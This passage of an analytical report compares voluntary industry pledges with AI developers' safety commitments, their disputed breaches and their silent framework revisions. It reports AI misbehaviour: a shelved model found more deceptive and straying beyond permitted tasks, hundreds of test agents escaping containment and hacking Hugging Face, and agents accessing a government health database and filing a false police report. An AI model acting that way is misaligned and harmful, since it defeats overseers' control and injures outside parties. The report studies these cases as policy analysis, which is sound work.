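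One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and the standard contained no emissions limit for them to enforce. Government rules had also expanded to cover 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things anyway.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists nearly 1,200 audited facilities and a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The trade association gives no figures for non-members, so the report doesn't show how much of the cut is due to the programme.

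King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute could pass its assessments to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore knew that a bad report could close a plant, while chemical companies risked at most embarrassment. But the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition between them, among other differences, so the threat of closure may not be the only reason its self-regulation worked better.

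### Emissions targets for 2020

Many companies set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked what happened to these targets using data from CDP, a non-profit that collects climate information from companies. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. That left 1,041 companies, which produced about 5% of the world's emissions and had promised an average cut of about 24%.

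| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the end | 320 | 30.7% |

Some of the companies in the last row had replaced their target with a more ambitious one for a later year, which is hardly a failure. Others seem to have dropped theirs quietly because they were going to miss it. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of these companies from the vanished target and the company's own emissions data, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies, there would be about 200 hidden failures, and the true failure rate would be 28%. The energy sector had only two declared failures, but 39% of its targets disappeared.

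The media reported on just 3 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, all of which had admitted it in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices over the three days around the news, no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders, and no worsening of media sentiment. Only one ratings agency lowered its environmental scores, and only for companies that had missed easy targets. Yet companies' media coverage and environmental scores had both improved when they first announced their targets.

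Two of the three companies that made the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did seem to suffer. Their shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% relative to what investors would have expected in the days around the articles, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that publicity could hurt companies that miss their targets. The companies that seemed to suffer were also the ones that had been honest, which gives others an incentive to hide missed targets.

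Companies that missed their targets went almost entirely unpunished, yet most companies reported meeting theirs. That doesn't mean the targets caused the cuts, since a company might have promised only what it was going to do anyway.

Jiang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for erosion. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, which the researchers think is consistent with companies learning that nobody checks. But the most enthusiastic companies usually adopt a new practice first, and the rest follow once it becomes fashionable, so later adopters would probably have worse records even if every missed target had been punished. A stronger test would compare companies that had seen a close competitor go unpunished for missing a target with companies that had not.

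### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. By October 2024 it had 144 members with 41% of the world's banking assets, according to IEEFA's *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency*, but a year later it no longer existed.

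ESG Dive (2025) traced most of the departures. The table also includes an Australian exit reported in InvestorDaily's *Is political pressure driving major banks to abandon net zero coalitions*, Japanese exits reported by Caproasia, and the closing date reported in Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves, followed by Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup |
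| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Canada's six largest banks leave |
| February–March 2025 | Macquarie of Australia leaves, and large Japanese banks begin to follow |
| April 2025 | The alliance relaxes its temperature goal, and the Dutch bank Triodos leaves in protest |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and calls a vote on ending membership |
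| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

The banks' net-zero pledge probably never changed much. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) used official European loan records and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to the sectors they had targeted or lend more for renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to cut emissions. The study covered only the first few years of a promise that ran to 2050, but its estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects in that period.

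In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, perhaps because shareholders expected the promise to lose the banks business. Banks that joined later saw no significant change. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem attribute this difference to declining credibility, which would be a sign of decay. Investors may also have anticipated the later signings and already adjusted the price.

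The alliance had shown other signs of weakening before it collapsed. It had adjusted its rules several times to keep the largest banks from leaving, including in 2024, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. In April 2025 it stopped requiring members to align their targets strictly with 1.5°C of warming and accepted "well below" 2°C, with 1.5°C as an aspiration. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left, and Triodos left because it wanted the stricter standard.

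The first departures look like a response to a shared political shock. All six American banks left within about five weeks, starting in early December 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. Republican state officials had been investigating all six, and the Texas attorney general ended his inquiries into four of them after they left. None of the banks gave politics as its reason. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists argue that banks needed little pressure to leave because such alliances had never made much business sense.

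The later exits are harder to explain by American politics alone. Barclays said in August that the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans because most global banks had left. This is close to an open statement of conditional compliance, though it was also a convenient excuse. The same month, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some EU banks with large American businesses were considering leaving because they feared being accused of bias against oil. Barclays, HSBC and UBS also have large American businesses, so they may have been reacting to the same threat as Goldman Sachs, only more slowly.

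Share prices offer some evidence that each departure made others more likely. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no significant effect, on average, on a bank's own share price, but that on several exit dates the shares of the banks that stayed fell. If investors thought membership became more of a burden each time a large bank left, the remaining banks had more reason to leave. The most plausible explanation is that politics started the departures and the shrinking membership contributed to later ones.

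The alliance's collapse gives little support to the erosion hypothesis. American officials were penalising banks for keeping the pledge, and members did not leave because breaches went unpunished. Most of the American banks kept their own net-zero targets after leaving. But Wells Fargo dropped its target in March 2025, and another group of states ended an investigation into the bank soon afterwards.

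HSBC and UBS fit the hypothesis a little better, because each made a smaller retreat before a larger one. Jezebel's *Big Banks Don't See Upside in Climate Promises Anymore* notes that in February 2025 HSBC postponed the net-zero target for its own operations from 2030 to 2050, and that a month later UBS moved its equivalent target from 2025 to 2035. Both banks left the alliance that summer. But the American banks had already left by then, and the same pressure could have caused both the delays and the departures.

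### A pledge with penalties: factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies already had voluntary codes of conduct for their suppliers. Auditors had visited some of the factories in the building under one such code, but their job did not include checking whether the building was sound.

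Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. The unions brought two cases in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

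Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies refused to sign, partly because they feared legal liability, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. No union was a party to it, so workers' representatives could not take a member to arbitration. Otherwise it worked in much the same way. It inspected several hundred factories, published the results, and barred well over a hundred from supplying any of its members for not making the required repairs.

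By late 2018 both schemes reported that about nine-tenths of the required repairs were complete. These figures are self-reported and the two groups of factories were not identical, but they don't suggest that the arbitration clause made a large difference to safety. Under both schemes, factory owners risked losing many foreign customers at once, while chemical companies in Responsible Care never faced a comparable threat.

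The Accord is also a useful test of the erosion hypothesis because most of its factories fell behind their repair deadlines in the first few years. The repairs continued anyway, probably because inspectors came back and owners could still lose orders. This suggests that small breaches don't lead to larger ones by themselves. Late repairs didn't have to bring immediate punishment as long as owners believed they couldn't put them off forever.

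The economist Laura Boudreau tested this kind of enforcement in a randomised experiment, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law requires factories to have joint worker-manager safety committees, but many factories neglected the rule. Members of the Alliance enforced it strictly at a random group of factories drawn from 84 of their suppliers. Those factories complied with the law much more than the others did, and measures of safety improved slightly. Because the factories were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to better factories volunteering, a problem that affects every study of Responsible Care.

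The binding terms may have affected how long the pledge lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned from the beginning, and some of its members moved to a looser successor. Brands and unions have renewed the Accord several times and extended it to Pakistan. But the brands that signed the Accord in 2013 were the ones willing to let unions take them to arbitration, so they may have been more committed to begin with.

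## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments, and what happened when they did not?

When AI developers made their commitments to the White House in 2023, nobody could inspect them the way Bangladesh Accord inspectors could enter a factory and check the wiring. The most systematic check on those commitments therefore relies on what the companies have published about themselves. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. They then looked for evidence on each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024.

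The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, scored 13%. Scores also differed greatly from one promise to another.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
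| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Red-teams for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies mostly did well on commitments that already suited their interests. For example, a developer wants customers to know what its model can do. All 16 companies met the second indicator just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The commitment with the highest average score, 92%, was to help people identify AI-made sound and images, but eight of the companies made no such models and passed largely by default. The other eight averaged 84%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

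The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The later group probably had less suitable practices to begin with. Seeing others go unpunished was one explanation for why companies that set emissions targets late also had poorer records, but it can't explain this gap, because two months was too short for anyone to learn that nobody was enforcing the promises.

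### What public disclosure can show

A zero in these scores means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company that keeps 80% of its promises and publishes evidence for two-thirds of those gets the same score, 53%, as one that keeps 53% and publishes evidence for all of them. The problem is worst for security, where describing defences in detail may help a thief. But at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

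The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. The wording of the commitments left a lot open to interpretation. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, and the whole team then settled the final scores.

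A single set of scores can't show whether compliance was improving or getting worse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* provides some earlier evidence, from a year after the first companies signed the commitments. OpenAI offered rewards for reporting security flaws but excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

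The gaps existed within the first year, so the pledge seems more likely to have been weak from the start than to have decayed.

### Who published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. Sixteen companies signed it at first, and four more joined later. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog that is often critical of AI developers, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had published only a draft, largely made up of placeholders, and did not replace it with a fuller version until August, six months late.

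By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had published no safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories it names (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai). The other twelve, or 60%, had kept the promise at least in form, and counts published in early 2026 also gave twelve. These twelve include the largest American developers, so the share of the most capable models covered by a framework is higher than 60%. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the biggest developers to publish and follow frameworks, so any later rise in the number would be weak evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

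A framework can be published on time and still be vague. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that the wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score only 54%, three times the current median. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there are no standardised external audits and little public information for an assessor to use. Most of what we know about compliance therefore comes from individual cases that a watchdog or a journalist happened to notice.

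### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety tests, for each major new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. About three weeks later, Google published a six-page document, and critics complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities.

Google defended the release as experimental and said it would publish full documentation once the model became generally available. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and it faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

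This was a small breach, if it was one at all. Google did publish the report, three weeks late, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone. Google's defence that the model was "experimental" matters more than the delay, because Google itself decides which models to call experimental. If the promise doesn't apply while a model has that label, a company can put off reporting for as long as it likes while millions of people use the model.

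### xAI's model over the limit

The clearest case is xAI's. In the framework it published in August 2025, the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

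Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's own tracking of company policies, objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act on a computer by themselves. A programmer who wants a bug fixed has less need of a model that is honest about politics or history, but does need the model's reports of the tests it ran to be true. In any case, the limit xAI had written a week earlier did not contain this exception, or at least not one clear enough for critics to accept.

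The Information reported the violation about a month after the release, following up a finding by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 that week, too late for it to apply to this release. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The limit may still have influenced the company somewhat, although a score that close could also come from luck or from training aimed at the test.

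### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

The law was in force by February 2026, and a possible first case soon followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and announced that it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or hiding its capabilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

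Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking its promise. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were meant only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed this model lacked that autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Critics who read the framework, including the lawyer Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

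The timing weakens OpenAI's defence more than the wording does. The company explained its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. If it had publicly amended the framework beforehand, nobody could have called the release a breach. A company that decides what its rule means only when the rule would bind it can in effect revise the rule without announcing a change.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even a successful case would have had little financial effect. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and a company of that size earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The studies of speeding drivers suggested that a modest penalty can still work if people expect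 it, but they have no reason to expect one until a regulator has imposed it.

A second dispute under the same law concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that OpenAI published for legal purposes in May 2026. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6's preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations.

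OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and put GPT-6 Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so these assessments can't fully replace the missing tiers. The omission concerns the danger OpenAI had been warning about most loudly, so it seems more serious than a paperwork breach.

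### Google's Deep Think

Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

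When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean that people had used an undisclosed frontier model for seven days.

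That inference is plausible but unproven. A mode that spends more computing time on each question can raise a score substantially without changing the underlying model. If Google did run additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to publish the results. It still seems odd to assume that an old evaluation could cover a jump of more than 50 points, whatever the model was called. Google faced no known penalty.

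### "The rule does not cover this model"

In four of these five disputes, the company argued that the rule did not cover this kind of model. The companies said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, Grok Code Fast 1 was for coding, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and Deep Think was a mode of a model that Google had already tested. In the fifth dispute, over the risk tiers, the company said it relied mainly on another framework. None of the companies argued that safety promises are a mistake, or that it was free to ignore them.

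These disputes are about how the promises apply rather than whether they are valid, which is fairly encouraging. But states at least face a hostile audience when they make excuses. When India defended its takeover of Goa, other governments on the Security Council could reject its argument directly. No independent body rules on an AI developer's excuse before the model is released, so the company usually acts on its own interpretation and argues about it afterwards.

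Exceptions of this kind can also accumulate. Coding is one of the main uses of advanced AI, and companies often introduce their newest systems as previews or as modes of an existing model. If all of those categories are exempt, the rule can cover fewer and fewer releases without any change to its text. The etiquette among colonial powers that Goettlich describes was similar, in that compliance looked perfect to anyone who counted only the places it covered.

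Some exceptions are reasonable, because developers write these rules before they know what the next model will be like, and a limit designed for a chatbot may suit another product poorly. A fair way to tell a genuine exception from a convenient one is to check whether the company stated it before it knew the test result, and none of the four defences clearly meets that standard.

### Promises kept at a cost

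The case for erosion would be much stronger if companies kept their promises only when it was easy. Two episodes suggest otherwise.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to apply stronger safeguards to any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. They included filters that block dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

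Filters like these slow a company's service down and sometimes turn away innocent questions. In research that Anthropic published in January 2025, a version of them raised the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and led it to refuse an extra 0.4% of ordinary requests. Anthropic accepted a burden like this before anyone had shown that it was necessary. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating doubt about the model's abilities as a reason for fewer safeguards. Anthropic's example is weakened by the fact that it had narrowed its security requirement for insiders about a week earlier, and that the promise made Opus 4 more expensive to run but did not delay its release.

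OpenAI gave up more when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its flagship by only weeks, but that is still a real sacrifice when rivals release new models every month or two.

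It is less certain whether this counts as keeping a commitment. A company that holds back a model it considers unsafe acts in the spirit of the Seoul promise, but it isn't clear that any published threshold required OpenAI to do so. OpenAI also made the decision while under investigation for a serious accident in July. It might have made the same choice without that pressure, or it might have wanted to avoid a second scandal. If it acted out of fear of a penalty, the episode supports the view that enforcement works and is weaker evidence that voluntary promises do.

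Compliance that requires a sacrifice is also harder to see than a breach. A company that delays a model for a month to finish its tests has little reason to announce the delay, and a watchdog has no reason to look for it. A list of known cases will therefore overrepresent breaches, just as a list of attempted seizures of territory leaves out those that governments considered but decided against.

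There is an opposite bias too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result would oblige a company to stop, the people running the test have a reason to hope for a different result. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if a company did give in to it, no breach would be visible, because the condition in its promise would never officially have been met.

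### When somebody outside the company was harmed

Regulators reacted very differently to an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing experimental models. They reached the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

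California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and subpoenaed the company for evidence in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of fifteen states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

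In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

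No court has yet tested these allegations. A company can follow its framework fully and still lose control of a model, so an accident is not necessarily a breach. But if Bonta is right about the internal policies, this would be a far larger breach than a late report.

Bonta bases the suit on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) finds that none of the claims relies on the state's AI safety law. The basic fine is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI organisations. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each organisation would owe $200,000, a trivial sum. Courts can count violations in other ways, for example by the number of customers misled, which might make the total enormous. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and he is seeking a court order to change how it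 works. Either could make the company regret its conduct, so this may be the first case in which a developer is punished.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the alleged breach was specific and the law had been written for exactly that situation, yet no known penalty followed. After the July attack, by contrast, a victim had a complaint, and the state was investigating within weeks. So far, severe consequences have followed harm to outsiders rather than departures from a written promise. Responsible Care showed a similar difference between accidents and routine pollution.

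### Larger breaches, or more visible ones?

The cases seem to get worse over time: a late report in March 2025, a release over a stated limit that August, missing safeguards in February 2026, and a cyberattack in July 2026. We would expect this pattern if small breaches eroded norms and led to larger ones.

The cases did not become steadily more serious. xAI's release in August 2025 went more directly against the core of the Seoul promise than most later cases did, because the company deployed a model that had crossed a limit xAI itself had set. The missing risk tiers of summer 2026 are a smaller matter, and they recur in the same form across three releases in about three months, which fits a tolerated level of noncompliance better than it fits escalation. The cases also involve three companies with different habits, so a more serious case at one company than at another need not mean that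 any of them became bolder.

Breaches have become easier to see. Before September 2023 no developer had a safety framework to violate, and most of the frameworks date from 2025. Since then watchdogs have started to compare each release with the company's promises, and the law has given journalists a reason to report the result. Suppose that developers made 10 checkable promises in 2024 and 40 in 2026, and broke a tenth of them each year. If watchdogs caught half of the breaches in 2024 and all of them in 2026, the average number on record would rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, even though companies kept breaking the same share of their promises.

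The figures for AI agents acting out of control present the same difficulty. Four non-profits sued five developers in November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how companies were reported to be investigating dozens of such events after the July attack, then hundreds, then thousands. The events included unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The numbers probably rose so quickly after one scandal largely because companies were searching their old records. But the events are real, and they would have been impossible with the models of 2023.

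That last point offers a third explanation, besides erosion and visibility. Models have become far more capable, so the same lapse can now do much more damage, even if developers are no more careless than before. A company that failed to monitor its test environment in 2023 risked very little, because a chatbot of that time could not have hacked its way out. In 2026, the same neglect ended in an attack on another company.

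Of these explanations, greater visibility and more capable models have much stronger evidence behind them than the idea that companies have become more willing to break their word. Measuring that willingness would require checking every major release against the promises in force at the time, using the same method each year, and reporting the share that fell short. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they scored the companies only once and stopped collecting evidence three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

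## Have AI developers weakened the commitments themselves?

A company can make its conduct match its promises by changing the promises. Suppose a developer keeps eight of its ten promises. If it deletes the other two, its compliance rises from 80% to 100%, although its behavior has not changed. Counting breaches would not reveal this, just as it would not have revealed that NASA was loosening its standards before the Challenger disaster.

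Some revisions correct mistakes or cover new dangers, so a changed promise isn't always weaker. Telling whether a revision weakened a promise requires comparing each old sentence with whatever replaced it.

### Comparing 43 versions

The most thorough comparison of framework versions is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 43 versions of the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one, including some that a company replaced without changing the version number. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have never issued a second numbered version, so the comparison is limited to the other seven companies. It covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

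Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu labels each commitment in the earlier version by what happened to it in the later one: kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. A commitment with no predecessor is an addition. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result. New wording with the same force doesn't count. For example, Microsoft materially weakened its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework every six months by changing the interval to at least every twelve months.

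The next step is to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is *announced* if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", so that change was partially announced. A change is *silent* if the account doesn't refer to it.

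The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, and it has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes when it revised its framework in April 2026. It announced 14, partially announced 10 and did not announce 3. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 13/27, or 48%. The lenient rate, which counts only the 3 that were not announced at all, is 3/27, or 11%.

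Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. So 64% of the changes were not fully announced, including 30% that were not announced at all. xAI made the other four revisions and did not explain any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these, or 75%.

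The 75% figure covers only the earlier commitments that developers changed. About 540 of the 710 commitments were in an earlier version. Developers weakened, removed or relocated around 43% of these and left a similar number unchanged. The 75% also excludes 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, there would be 249 changes for the better and 230 for the worse.

But that would be too generous, since some additions partly replace something the company removed. Counting also gives every commitment the same weight, so a new promise to publish a report would cancel out the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Developers loosened existing promises about three times as often as they tightened them, but the totals can't show whether a whole framework now requires less, because that depends on what the promises were.

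### Which companies drive the totals

| Company | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 | 88% | 48 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 | 65% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 | 59% | 19 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 |
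| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |

Anthropic made 45% of all the weakenings, and Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI together made 77%. But the tendency to weaken commitments doesn't depend on any one company. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that weakened a commitment falls from 75% to 67%, and if each company counts equally, however many changes it made, the average is 71%. Meta is the only company that strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened.

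Anthropic's share is large partly because it had promised more and so had more to take back. Zhu traced 73 commitments from Anthropic's first policy, compared with 17 from Naver's.

The twelve pairs also leave out six of Anthropic's eight revisions. For five of those six, Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so no change could be silent. Zhu separately checked one of the five, the April 2026 update from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of its 61 commitments, Anthropic had weakened four and added one. The company's changelog described the changes as mostly clarifications.

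On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In its April 2026 revision, for example, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Anthropic's two revisions narrow the overall gap. Their rates were about the same, at 62% for weakenings and 64% for strengthenings, while the other companies' rates were about 79% and 48%.

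On the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, because companies said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The gap arises mostly because they were more likely to describe a weakening so vaguely that a reader couldn't tell what had happened.

Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs describe weakenings more vaguely than other changes. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the details, much as specialists at NASA each saw only part of the problem. That would explain why changelogs are vague, but not why they are vaguer about weakenings. Alternatively, organisations may advertise what they add and say less about what they give up. This explanation fits the strict figures better, though it doesn't require anyone to have intended to deceive.

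A longer explanation doesn't seem to identify changes more fully. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, but the strict rate was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% for those after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. Still, a company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, and Zhu proposes that the law require such a list.

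### How reliable is the coding?

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the coding. It assisted with the first pass over all 710 commitments, then repeated the work three times as a check. Zhu reviewed 244 results individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined all 249 on which any of the repeat runs disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with the final codes on whether a commitment had changed, and in which direction, was at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether the company had announced the change, agreement was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or only partially announced.

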